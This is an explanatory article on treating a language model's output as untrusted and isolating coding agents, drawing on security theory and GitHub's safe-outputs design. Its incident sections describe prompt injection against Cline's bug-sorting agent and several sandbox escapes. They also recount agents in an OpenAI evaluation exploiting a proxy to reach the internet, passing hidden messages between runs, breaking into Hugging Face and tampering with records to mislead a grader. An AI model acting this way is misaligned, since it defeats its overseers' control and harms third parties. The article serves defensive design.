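# Passing an untrusted AI model's output across a trust boundary safely

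## What a trust boundary is and why a model's output starts out untrusted

A trust boundary is a point in a computer system where data passes from a part the operators do not rely on to a part they do. A website has one where a visitor's form entry reaches the database. A system built around a large language model has one wherever a person, a program or another model acts on what the model wrote. The producing side of the boundary is the environment where the model runs, and the receiving side is the environment that acts on the output. Untrusted output is anything a model produces or changes that the receiving side must not rely on until somebody has constrained or checked it. The term describes how the receiving side treats the output, so even a correct bug fix is untrusted until it has passed a check.

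### A bug report, a coding agent and a release

Suppose a small team maintains a command-line tool. Its source code is in a public repository, a shared store of the project's files and their history, where anyone may file a bug report. A coding agent (a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands) reads each report and looks through the code, then writes a fix and proposes it to the team. If the team accepts the fix, a build machine assembles a new version and sends it to a package registry, the public service from which users' computers download updates.

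The agent's output crosses a trust boundary in several places. The bug reporter reads the agent's reply, and a maintainer reads its explanation and the changed lines. A second model may review the same material. The test machine runs the project's tests, including any that the agent edited, and the build machine runs build scripts that the agent could have altered. A maintainer may also try the fix on a laptop. The project publishes the output both as a public reply and as a release whose installer may run commands on every user's computer.

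Something close to this happened in February 2026 to Cline, a coding tool whose developers used a model to sort incoming bug reports. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown actor reportedly combined prompt injection against that sorting workflow with a poisoned build cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse, to obtain credentials for publishing Cline's package. An unauthorized version appeared on February 17. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), a public security advisory, records a single altered file, which made the installer add OpenClaw, an unrelated and non-malicious agent, to the user's machine. The Cline team published a corrected version about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads before then. The team also revoked the stolen token and changed its publishing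 method so that the build service now proves its identity for a release. A team that drew trust boundaries only along the intended path from fix to release would have missed the one at the sorting workflow, because sorting bug reports is not a step in releasing software.

### Three reasons for distrust

The simplest reason not to trust a model's output is that models make mistakes. The agent may misread the report, repair the wrong function, or delete a test that was failing for a good reason. Because these errors aren't deliberate attempts to get past a safeguard, a team can measure how often its tests catch them and expect roughly the same rate next month, provided the work stays similar. The safeguard must handle a steady supply of mistakes, some of them repeated, since two runs of one model may well go wrong in the same way.

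Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In the example, the bug report contains sentences meant for the agent instead of the maintainers. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how models handle text. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor's form entry ends up running as a database command. Developers can eliminate this flaw with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it works with, and predicts the next token.

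Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that if a system decides what counts as a command only from the content of a single token stream, some attacker-written text will pass for a command with non-zero probability, because the attacker can imitate whatever features the model has learned to recognize. Their argument is a proof sketch, and the probability could in principle be very small. It rules out a guarantee from training alone, but it does not show that training is useless, and Bhattarai and Vu do not say that it is.

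But an average success rate is a poor guide against an attacker. A filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 gives little protection on a public bug tracker, where someone can file several hundred reports and reword each one after seeing what failed. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases for this reason. However, the attack has to arrive in something the model reads, so a team with a record of the agent's inputs knows which runs an outsider could have influenced.

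That record doesn't help if the model itself has aims its developers did not intend. Training might leave a model inclined to protect some goal of its own, or just to get around a restriction that keeps it from finishing a task. Clean inputs then don't show that the output is safe. Safeguards have to withstand the model as an insider, since it takes part in every run and may have read the tests it has to pass. If it can recognize an evaluation, its good record there is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A second copy of the same model is a doubtful reviewer because it may share the aim. GitHub, the code-hosting company, already designs for a similar threat, and its *Under the hood* starts from the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it should not.

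These causes are hard to tell apart from outside. A deleted security check looks the same in the repository whether the agent made a mistake, followed a stranger's instructions or removed it deliberately. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey, Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" could defeat, and that list fits a language model fairly well. If a safeguard works whatever the cause, the receiving side doesn't have to identify the cause, which it usually can't do.

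### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity means protecting trusted data and actions from influence by untrusted sources. Confidentiality concerns the opposite flow, and means keeping private data from reaching those who should not have it. In the example, integrity fails when a stranger's bug report changes what users install, and confidentiality fails when a password or unreleased code appears in the agent's public reply.

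*GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes a confidentiality flaw that the security company Noma found in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a service for running agents on repositories. A bug report in an organization's public repository could lead the agent to disclose data from the organization's private ones. This was possible because the agent had read access across the organization and could post public comments (Cross, 2026, *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*). An agent that could read only the public repository would have had nothing private to disclose. Nobody has confirmed a real attack that used the flaw. Leaked secrets often lead to integrity failures as well. In the Cline case, a stranger's text led to the leak of a publishing credential, which then allowed someone to publish an unauthorized package.

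Researchers working for the US military formalized both flows in the 1970s by giving programs and files ordered levels. The confidentiality rule named after Bell and LaPadula, whose work began with *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), lets a program read only at or below its own secrecy level and write only at or above it, so secrets can move only upward. Kenneth Biba reversed the rule in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), letting a program read only at or above its own integrity level and modify only at or below it, so influence can move only downward. If a program reads file A and then modifies file B, B's level is no higher than the program's, which is no higher than A's. The same holds at each step in a chain of programs, so the last file's level is never higher than the first's.

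A single scale cannot determine both who may read data and who may modify it. Biba's example was a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, but hardly anyone should be able to modify it, because emergency logistics depends on it. Similarly, an open-source repository is open for anyone to read, but few people should be able to change it.

The strict form of Biba's rule makes the coding agent impossible, because an agent with the release's integrity level may not read the bug report, and an agent with the bug report's level may not modify the release. Biba also described two looser policies, both of which closely resemble how some agents work today.

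Under the low-water mark policy, a program starts at a high integrity level and drops to the level of the lowest thing it reads. Borrowing from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, David C recommends a similar rule for models, in which a model that processes information from some party drops to that party's privileges. Biba thought the low-water mark policy had "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program could cut itself off from files it needed and recover only by starting over. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything but must itself validate what it reads. An agent that reads public bug reports while holding permission to change the release is in effect following the ring policy, with the model's judgment in place of the validation code. Biba made that policy depend on program verification, or proof that the code behaves as it should, and nobody has such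 a proof for a large language model.

Biba's access rules also deal only with threats from outside a program, such as false data. He relied on verification to deal with faults inside the program, which may be malicious "or, more likely, incorrect". This is the best argument for treating a model's output as untrusted from the start, not only after the model has read something suspicious. If the agent starts at a low integrity level, the rules cover prompt injection, error and unintended aims. If it starts at the release's high level and drops only after reading a stranger's text, they cover only prompt injection.

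The drawback is that a useful fix can reach users only through a deliberate exception called endorsement, which is a decision to treat a value derived from untrusted data as trusted. A maintainer who accepts the agent's change is endorsing it, even if nobody on the team thinks of it that way.

Withholding inputs also does more for confidentiality than for integrity. Purdue University's lecture slides *CS590U Access Control* point out that a program cannot leak a secret it has not read but can introduce bad data without having read any. A team can protect its publishing token by keeping it out of the agent's environment, but it can't protect its code the same way, since an agent that has seen only clean files can still write a bad line. If the agent has to read private data, even harmless-looking output may carry some of it through a covert channel, which conveys information through something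 not meant to convey it.

### Least privilege, privilege separation and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The coding agent needs to read the repository, edit its own working copy and run tests, but it does not need the publishing token, access to the organization's other repositories, or permission to write to a cache that the release job will later use. Removing these privileges limits the damage from any of the three causes and leaves fewer programs to examine after something goes wrong.

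Least privilege cannot remove a dangerous power that the job requires, such as changing the repository or publishing. Privilege separation deals with this by splitting the system so that the part exposed to untrusted data cannot take powerful actions. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) applied this to OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*. An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to a small monitor process, which checks the request against a list of those allowed at that stage and shuts down if the request is not on it. For example, the exposed process can request a digital signature but never receives the signing key. The split contained OpenSSH vulnerabilities, including some discovered only after it was built.

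In the bug-fix example the agent would take the exposed role, and a short conventional program holding the write permission would take the monitor's. The parallel is imperfect. A request for a signature has a narrow legitimate form, whereas a proposed change to source code can make the finished product do almost anything, and a monitor that checks only whether the agent may propose changes will pass a ruinous one. (Saltzer and Schroeder's own "separation of privilege" is a different principle, despite the name. It calls for two keys held by different parties, as when two maintainers must both approve a release.)

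An agent without that split is liable to become a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, even though the user had no permission to write to that file. The compiler held one authority from the user and another from the system, and Hardy wrote that it had "no way to keep them apart".

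The coding agent is in the same position as the compiler. It can edit the repository, and it acts partly on text from strangers who can't. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and authorizes its use. The compiler would write statistics through its own capability and debugging output through the one the user supplied, so a user with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a working reference to it.

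That works because a programmer decides in advance which reference each line of the compiler will use. A model makes that choice at run time, after reading the stranger's text together with the maintainers' instructions, and a persuasive report could lead it to use the wrong reference. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Capabilities still help, but only if something outside the model determines which ones each run receives.

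### What the receiving side can do with the output

The receiving side can take four kinds of measures. It can restrict the output's form, for example by accepting only a category from a fixed list or a change confined to certain files, and reject everything else. A simple program can enforce this without understanding the content, so it accepts a wrong category from the list as easily as the right one. The receiving side can also rewrite the output, for example by turning the agent's public reply into plain text with no links or hidden markup. Rewriting removes parts that could do harm when a browser or an editor opens them, but it doesn't remove misleading sentences.

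The receiving side can also check the output with tests, a human reviewer, another model or a mathematical proof. Or it can limit what acting on the output can change. For example, it can run the new code in a sandbox, which restricts the files, programs and networks a process can reach, or release it to a few users first and keep the old version ready. Of the four approaches, only checking addresses whether the bug fix works, and the result is only as reliable as the checker, who may be tired, mistaken or deceived.

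A distinction from Bhattarai and Vu helps in choosing among these. They separate authorization security, which means that no forbidden action takes place, from overall safety, which means that no harm does. Authorization security doesn't guarantee overall safety, because a person with permission to send email can still send something harmful. Restrictions on form and limits on effect can do a great deal to prevent forbidden actions, and they don't depend on the model's cooperation. But the agent's bug fix is a permitted action, so if it has a subtle flaw, a check has to find it or a limit has to keep the damage small until someone notices.

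## Keeping the model's environment apart from the one that uses its output

While a coding agent fixes a bug, it also installs packages, starts processes and edits settings, and anything it leaves on the machine can affect what runs there next. Reviewing the fix doesn't cover these changes. If a maintainer reads every changed line of code and then builds the release on the same machine, the unreviewed changes can still affect the build.

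### A handoff between two machines

The remedy is to use two environments and let only a few files, chosen in advance, pass between them. In the bug-fix example, an automated system outside the model's control first starts a disposable machine for a single run. It builds the machine from a trusted image and copies in the repository at a known version. The machine may be a container, which shares its host's operating system kernel, or a virtual machine, which has its own kernel and is usually harder to escape from. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape a container and take full control of its host, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

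The model runs next, on a machine that holds as few secrets as possible and never the publishing token. The model's API key is harder to leave out because the agent can't run without it. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, a guide to running the company's coding agent inside GitHub's automation service, describes a separate proxy process that uses the key on the agent's behalf. The action also stops the agent from running commands as an administrator, which protects secrets held in memory. OpenAI warns against relying on read-only mode alone to protect these secrets, because the agent still runs with elevated privileges in that mode.

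When the agent finishes, the outside system copies out the expected artifacts, which are files or records deliberately passed from one stage of a process to the next. These might be a short report and a patch, which records the lines and files changed relative to a known version. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft for the company's agent service, requires the agent's requests to pass through GitHub's artifact storage, which logs and controls access. It prohibits sending them through environment variables, network connections or shared file systems.

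The system then destroys the machine, including its disk and any temporary credentials. If the system stopped only the agent's own process, anything the agent had started in the background would keep running.

The receiving team opens the artifacts in a fresh machine or container, built from trusted sources and containing nothing the model could have altered except the output handed over. Once the team has applied the patch and run the tests, the agent's code could have changed anything in that environment, so the team should discard it and build the release in another fresh one.

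Teams that use GitHub's automation service can get part of this protection with little extra work. The steps in a job run on one machine, while separate jobs normally run on separate machines. OpenAI advises running Codex as the last step of a job so that later steps don't inherit unexpected changes. In its sample workflow, Codex reviews a proposed change in one job, and a second job posts the review as a comment. The second job receives only the text of Codex's final message, and its script treats that text as a value, not as code. The sample also gives the first job permission to write to pull requests, GitHub's term for proposed changes, although only the second job posts anything. A stricter version would remove that permission from the first job.

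But some ready-made components in a job run cleanup code after the last listed step, and several of them save files to a shared cache at that point. Although OpenAI's advice protects the later steps of the same job, it doesn't stop altered files from leaving the machine through that cache.

### What the second machine must not inherit

Besides source code, the agent's working folder and machine hold many things that take effect as soon as an ordinary program uses them.

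| What the model may leave behind | Why it matters on the receiving side |
|---|---|
| Running processes | A background process can change a file after somebody has checked it, or read a secret that a later step loads. |
| Git hooks and settings | Git, the program that tracks a project's history, runs scripts called hooks and other configured helpers during routine operations. A maintainer can set them off without meaning to run anything. |
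| Editor tasks | Project files can tell a code editor to run commands, in some cases without a further request from the user. |
| Language interpreters | A project can contain its own copy of the program that executes its code. An editor that finds and starts this copy will start an altered one just as readily. |
| Caches | A later job restores the stored files and runs them as if it had made them itself. |
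| Memory files | A later run of the model reads the notes as part of its input, so a planted instruction or a wrong conclusion outlives the run that wrote it. |
| Access to local services | A service with more rights than the agent can do work that the agent may not do, and the results remain after the agent's process ends. |

Handing over a patch leaves most of these behind, because projects don't normally track running processes, installed interpreters or Git's local settings. Editor tasks are often tracked, however. When they are, a patch can change them like any other file, so the receiving side has to check for such changes.

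### Escapes through trusted programs

A coding agent on a developer's laptop often shares the machine with the programs that use its output. A sandbox confines the agent's process to the project folder, while the editor, Git and other tools work in the same folder from outside the sandbox. Pillar Security, which sells a product for monitoring this arrangement, spent several months looking for ways to escape the sandbox. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven findings across four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent could escape without breaking the sandbox, by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run, load or treat as safe.

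Cohen and colleagues sort the findings into four failure modes, the largest of which involves project configuration that is in effect code. Three of these cases were in Cursor. Its Python extension, running outside the sandbox, started an interpreter that the agent had modified. Cursor's rules protected Git's settings only in their usual location, so the editor's Git extension acted on settings kept elsewhere. Cursor also ran commands from a hook configuration file that the agent could write. In Antigravity, the agent could write an editor task that the host later ran automatically, despite Secure Mode.

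Another failure mode is approving commands by name. Codex kept a list of commands it treated as safe, but one that normally only displays information could do more when given certain arguments. Isolation can also fail when the agent can reach privileged local services. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all let the agent contact Docker, a service for running containers that has wide powers over the developer's computer and was outside the sandbox. The last failure mode is relying on a denylist, which permits everything it doesn't explicitly forbid. Antigravity's macOS sandbox used one that missed some operating system features that could run code outside the sandbox.

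According to Pillar, the vendors have fixed five of the seven flaws. Cursor's interpreter flaw has a published advisory, and Cursor 3.0.0 patched the product's other two flaws, one of which is CVE-2026-48124. OpenAI corrected the command list in Codex 0.95.0, and the finders received a bounty for a high-severity bug. Pillar lists the Docker problem as fixed, with a single advisory for the three products. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. It said an attack using the macOS flaw would need social engineering, or a user who trusts a repository containing a prompt injection. Pillar lists no fix for either Antigravity flaw.

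Google's reasoning is somewhat convincing for outside attackers, though developers trust repositories all the time. It is less convincing for an agent that tries to get around a restriction on its own initiative, because such an agent doesn't need a malicious repository. Pillar has a commercial interest in showing that sandboxes are inadequate, but five fixes suggest that the vendors took the problems seriously. The series doesn't establish how often agents escape in practice, because Pillar's researchers were looking for escapes.

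A disposable machine would have removed most of the danger from all seven findings, because the developer's editor, credentials and Docker service would have been on a different machine. But the configuration flaws become dangerous again if a maintainer copies the whole project folder to their own machine and opens it.

### Caches and memory as shared state

Disposable machines can still share data that outlasts them. Build jobs often need the same packages, so an automation service stores them in a cache under a name, or key, and restores them for the next job that uses that key. If an untrusted job can write a cache entry that a trusted job later restores, the two jobs share state even though they never run on the same machine.

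Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms that, before the February 2026 compromise, a model sorted bug reports in a workflow that shared a cache with the one that published a new version every night. The team had restricted the sorting workflow to reading the repository and writing to bug reports. Willison (2026) explained in a March 6 note that it had no access to the secrets for publishing releases. However, any GitHub user could start it by filing a report, and its model could run commands. Those commands could replace the cached packages that the nightly workflow, which had the publishing secrets, was about to restore.

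The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1 and received no answer. In *Clinejection*, written as adnanthekhan (2026), he found that the production release workflow did not use the cache. This gave little protection because the nightly credentials could also publish production releases.

Somebody very probably poisoned the cache, but the evidence that they used the model to do it is circumstantial. Between January 31 and February 3, the nightly workflow failed several times in a way that fits a poisoned cache. Khan called the sorting workflow the most obvious route but said the first step was unclear. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, which reconstructs the timeline of the case, lists a series of test bug reports that the suspected attacker opened and closed in late January.

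Khan went public on February 9. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within half an hour, and it also stopped using caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials. It tried to replace the credentials too, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the package registry, and left the exposed one active. The management page the team checked showed no active tokens. Closing the cache route prevented further leaks, but the token that had already leaked would keep working until Cline revoked it, and eight days later somebody used it to publish the unauthorized release. Cline had replaced the tokens for its editor extensions, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the incident did not affect the extensions.

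GitHub has since restricted access to its Actions cache. Every workflow used to receive write access to a shared cache for its branch, whatever permissions its author had set, according to GitHub's proposal for the new controls. In *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), GitHub announced on June 26 that a workflow would get read-only access if people other than the repository's collaborators can trigger it and it runs in the context of the project's main branch. GitHub also now offers a setting, cache-mode, that directly restricts cache access for each workflow or job. In the proposal, GitHub recommended giving agents no cache access.

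The June change depends on who can start a workflow, but the danger also depends on what the workflow reads. For example, an agent that sorts the day's bug reports every night reads text written by strangers. Because it runs on a schedule, it keeps full write access by default, so its operators have to restrict the cache themselves.

Memory needs separate attention because it can cause harm without a program executing anything. An agent may keep notes between runs about how the project is organized or which fixes have failed. If a bug report leads it to note that a security check is obsolete, the agent may act on that note in a later run without seeing the report. A scan for altered programs would not flag the note.

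In GitHub's design for its own agents, this memory is a Git repository with a separate branch for each of four integrity levels. From most to least trusted, they are "merged", "approved", "unapproved" and "none". A run's level comes from its guard policy, whose settings include trusted users and bots, blocked users and a minimum integrity level. Each run writes only to the branch for its level. The cache key also includes an eight-character digest of the policy, so GitHub can detect policy changes.

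GitHub's specification defines cache poisoning as a "Bell-LaPadula write-up violation", but the rule it describes is Biba's, since Bell and LaPadula's allows writing upward. Under Biba's rule, relabeling the single shared cache in the Cline case would not have helped, because the sorting workflow may not write to a high-integrity cache and the release workflow may not read from a low-integrity one. Despite the misattribution, GitHub's design separates the writers as Biba's rule requires.

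Runs at the same level still share a branch, so one bad run can mislead the next. A run's level depends on its policy, not on the quality of what the model writes, so even a run at the highest level can leave bad notes.

### A package proxy that became the boundary

The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began in an environment that already ran each test in its own isolated, disposable container. The models were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models had no direct internet access. In its first account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the only permitted network use was to install packages through an internal proxy, which fetched them from public registries and kept copies. The proxy was JFrog's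 Artifactory.

The Artifactory proxy could contact the internet on a container's behalf. It also accepted files from agents, served many runs at once, and remained in place after their containers were gone. Many of the runs shared the same credential for it. In May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the proxy asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, until agents in runs that were supposed to be separate were using the proxy as a message board. The shared credential let them do this without exploiting a security flaw. By May 26, agents had also exploited a flaw in the proxy to make it reach the internet for them.

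A monitoring alert on June 27 led staff to the message board and the evaluation behind it, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the agents' activity made the proxy unavailable. OpenAI took it offline the next day and brought up a rebuilt one that did not have the shared credential and blocked the known vulnerable paths. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. On July 8 agents reached the internet again, and they soon rebuilt the message board by writing messages into folder names.

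On July 9 one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked that attempt as intended, but the agent then got through by exploiting the proxy, which was the permitted route.

Agents then looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16 before the company knew whose agents they were, reports that they got in through its data-processing system, where a malicious dataset caused a worker machine to run code. As with the project settings in Pillar's findings, a trusted program executed something that looked like data. From that machine, the agents collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. According to OpenAI's later report, they ran code on 41 worker machines and downloaded four private code repositories.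 Hugging Face closed the code paths the dataset had exploited, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

The proxy's cache also caused trouble inside OpenAI. In one run, agents made the proxy store an image they supplied under the name of a trusted container image, so a later run that requested the trusted image could have received theirs instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any run received it. On July 19, agents using a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting the earlier containers would not have prevented this, because the keys and code were in the proxy.

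Karliner (2026) argues in *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples*, a post for Pillar, that the proxy, one trusted component, became the entire boundary. OpenAI described the proxy as the agents' main way out, which supports that claim for the test runs, although some other research workloads also had a controlled web cache. Karliner also calls the incident a denylist failure, which is less convincing because OpenAI had blocked direct access and permitted a single route. The incident is closer to the Docker finding, in which a service with broader access did what the agent could not do itself.

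Fortune (2026) reports that JFrog has fixed the flaw that gave the models internet access. In a July 28 note, Willison (2026) counts eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in Artifactory's release notes. However, repairing known flaws was not enough in early July, when agents got past the rebuilt proxy within days. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from that environment and now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control.

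A team can often avoid a live proxy by copying the necessary packages onto the machine before the agent starts. If the team can't predict which packages the agent will need, it can give each run its own read-only store of approved packages with no connection to the internet. An agent could not leave messages for other runs in such a store, and a flaw in the store would not by itself give the agent internet access.

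An ordinary bug-fixing agent puts less pressure on its sandbox than the models in this incident did. They were unusually persistent and were working on a hacking test with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure on the same test can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. The proxy's weaknesses would still be there, though, for a model that did try to exploit them.

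### The costs of isolation

A fresh machine has to reinstall its tools and packages on every run. Khan estimated that caching saves "a few minutes" on release builds and considered integrity more important. One developer who replied to GitHub's cache proposal had removed caching from a project because the speedup wasn't worth the risk, but thought the decision was harder for bigger systems. A large project that builds hundreds of times a day would lose more time without a cache. As a compromise, GitHub's read-only access lets untrusted workflows restore packages that a trusted workflow has saved. This follows Biba's rule, but the team has to maintain an extra workflow.

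Missing tools are a more awkward problem because they can make an agent test the boundary. On May 8, an agent in an OpenAI training run was given a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive links it couldn't open, and it tried to compromise the proxy. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The figures don't prove that impossible tasks cause escapes, since agents that work longer also have more time to explore, and OpenAI found that longer runs were more likely to join the board. An operator who cuts off the network should still make sure the agent can do its task without it. It also helps to give the agent a legitimate way to stop. GitHub's specification does this by requiring support for messages that report a missing tool or missing data.

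An agent without memory also repeats work. It may spend the first part of every run rediscovering how the project is organized, or try a fix that failed last week. Maintainers can preserve some of this knowledge by reading the agent's notes and adding the useful ones to the project's documentation, but this takes time and requires them to endorse what they add.

Destroying a machine can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI took the compromised proxy offline in July, it preserved the proxy's storage. A team that deletes its machines after every run needs to record logs from outside the machine while the model is working. The logs should be stored where the model can't edit them, especially since some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records to mislead an automated grader.

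OpenAI said that its first emergency controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and a small team will feel similar pressure to make exceptions. If the team can maintain only one strict separation, the best place for it is around the publishing credentials and every cache and service that the release job uses. The agent's test runs can share a cache among themselves at lower risk, as long as no release job restores it. A poisoned entry in that cache can spoil a test result or a proposed fix, but it still has to get past a maintainer to reach users.

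## Structured requests carried out by a separate privileged step

An isolated agent can't change anything outside its machine, but useful work often requires such changes. The bug-fixing agent may have to reply to the person who reported the bug, label the report, or open a new issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or other entry in a project's tracker). Instead of giving the agent permission to do these things, the operators can have it write its requests in a fixed format. A separate program that has the permission then checks each request and carries out the acceptable ones.

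The format usually comes from a schema, a machine-readable statement of which fields and values a message may contain. Many schemas describe messages in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. A schema for labeling bug reports might require an issue number and one label from a list of four, and allow nothing else.

### How a schema constrains generation

Developers can describe the format in the prompt, but the model may still drop a bracket or invent a field. Constrained generation prevents this. The server running the model converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid messages. The model generates its answer one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. Before picking one, the server excludes every token that would break the grammar.

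Suppose a severity field may contain only "low" or "high", and the model has just written the opening quotation mark of the value. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to "critical", 0.3 to "high" and 0.1 to "low". The software removes "critical" and divides the other two by 0.4, their total, so that they add up to one again. "High" now has a probability of 0.75 and "low" has 0.25. In symbols, if A is the set of allowed tokens and p(v) is the model's probability for token v, the adjusted probability of an allowed token is

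p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), with the sum taken over every token u in A,

and every other token gets zero. Tokens don't always line up with the parts of a message. A single token may contain the end of one value, a comma and the start of the next field, so the software has to check all of its characters.

If the software works correctly and the model finishes its message, the message will have the right form, no matter how persuasive the text in the model's input was. An attacker therefore can't make the model produce a label outside the four allowed. A message that hits a length limit can still break off halfway.

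A message can have the correct form and still contain a wrong answer. In the severity example, the model favored "critical", but the software excluded that value, so the receiving program gets "high" with no sign that anything was excluded. When none of the permitted values fits, the model still has to produce one, unless the designer has included a value such as "unknown". A grammar also can't ensure that issue 412 exists or that the bug is real. Some rules about the message itself are hard to express as a grammar, such as the rule that a comment on several lines of code must start on an earlier line than it ends. GitHub enforces that rule with a separate check that compares the two fields.

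Most useful requests also need at least one free-text field, where the grammar allows almost anything. The body of a valid issue can contain a false claim that somebody has fixed a vulnerability, or instructions for the next model that reads it.

### Why the receiving side checks again

Constrained generation covers only the text that a model produces under the constraint, but a request may reach the receiving side by another route. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, for example, an agent can submit requests through a command-line program, according to the service's *Safe Outputs* reference guide. A shell command can assemble any JSON. Another process on the agent's machine might also alter a valid request before the handoff. The receiving side therefore has to validate the message it receives against its own copy of the schema.

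This check can still fail if two programs parse the same message differently. The JSON standard recommends that each name in an object appear only once, but it doesn't forbid repeats. Suppose a request contains two fields called "repo", the first naming the team's repository and the second naming somebody else's. Some parsers keep the first value, some keep the last, and some reject the message. If the validator keeps the first and the program that executes the request keeps the last, the validator approves the team's repository but the program writes to somebody else's.

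Apache CouchDB, a database system, had a flaw of this kind until 2017. Its JavaScript validation code used the last copy of a repeated field, while its Erlang core used the first. An ordinary user could therefore pass validation and still receive an administrator's role. The developers fixed this by making the Erlang code use the last copy too.

Making two parsers agree on repeated names is fragile because somebody may later add a third parser. Rejecting repeated names is safer, as is parsing the message once and giving every later program a fresh copy written from the result. GitHub's sample code takes the second approach. It parses the agent's request into an object in memory, which can hold only one value per name, and writes a new line of JSON from that object. It adds the request's type last, so a type supplied by the agent can't replace the real one.

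In August 2026, GitHub also began requiring the receiving side to pass on only the fields that the schema or configuration declares, and it restricted edits to existing comments. Until then, an agent could supply the ID of the comment to edit. Now the job accepts such an ID only if the operators have let the agent choose its targets and have listed that exact comment.

### Read-only agents and privileged jobs

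GitHub's service runs the agent in a job whose access token can read the repository but not change it. The agent sends its requests to a gateway, a small server in its own container, which checks each one against the schema and adds it to a file. GitHub makes none of the requested changes until the agent has exited. A later job then downloads the file, validates the requests again and executes those that pass.

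That job also has limited permissions. If it only creates issues, it can write issues but not change code. Operators can also give different kinds of request separate credentials, so that the part that posts comments can't start other workflows. The specification classes the agent as untrusted, the gateway as semi-trusted and the later job as trusted. The gateway can catch mistakes early, but the design doesn't depend on it alone.

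The specification states the central rule in set notation. Let W be the set of all write permissions. For every workflow,

permissions(agent job) ∩ W = ∅.

The symbol ∩ means what two sets have in common, and ∅ is the empty set, so the agent's job and the set of write permissions have nothing in common. A related rule covers credentials. Let C be the set of credentials that the later job uses to write to GitHub or to look up whom a message may mention. At every moment t from the agent's start to its end,

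accessible credentials(agent, t) ∩ C = ∅.

A program can check the permissions rule by reading the workflow file. The credentials rule is harder to verify because a credential might leak through a log, an environment variable or a forgotten file. GitHub assigns this check to a manual security audit.

Neither rule prevents an attack through a shared cache like Cline's, so the two jobs also need separate caches.

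GitHub runs a detection job between the agent's job and the privileged one. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes it as a second agent that looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations in the recorded requests and any patch. It has no write permission and returns only a pass or a fail. By default it uses the same AI engine as the original agent, so the two agents may share an unintended aim.

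A fail normally stops all the writes. Operators can instead choose a warning mode, which treats kinds of request differently. A new issue still goes ahead, but with a prominent warning. A direct change to an existing pull request's branch becomes a new pull request that somebody can review. The job drops requests to merge a pull request, close an issue or add a label. This division seems sensible, since a reader can see the warning on a new issue before acting on it, whereas a merge takes effect immediately.

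### The seven validation stages

The October 2026 version of the specification puts the checks in a fixed order:

1. **Schema.** The request must have the fields and types of value that the schema requires. A new issue needs a title and a body, for example.
2. **Limits.** The number of requests of each type must not exceed the maximum that the operators have set. If it does, the job rejects every request of that type.
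3. **Sanitization.** The job rewrites text fields to remove or neutralize content that could do harm when GitHub displays or processes it. It rejects a request that it can't make safe.
4. **Link filtering.** If the operators have listed permitted web domains, the job replaces links to any others with a notice. There is no list by default, so this stage then lets every domain through.
5. **Target authorization.** Any other repository named as the destination must be on the operators' list.
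6. **Reference resolution.** An agent may ask for a new issue and a comment that mentions it before the issue has a number. It uses a temporary ID, which the job now replaces with the real number. If the job can't find the matching item, it rejects the request.
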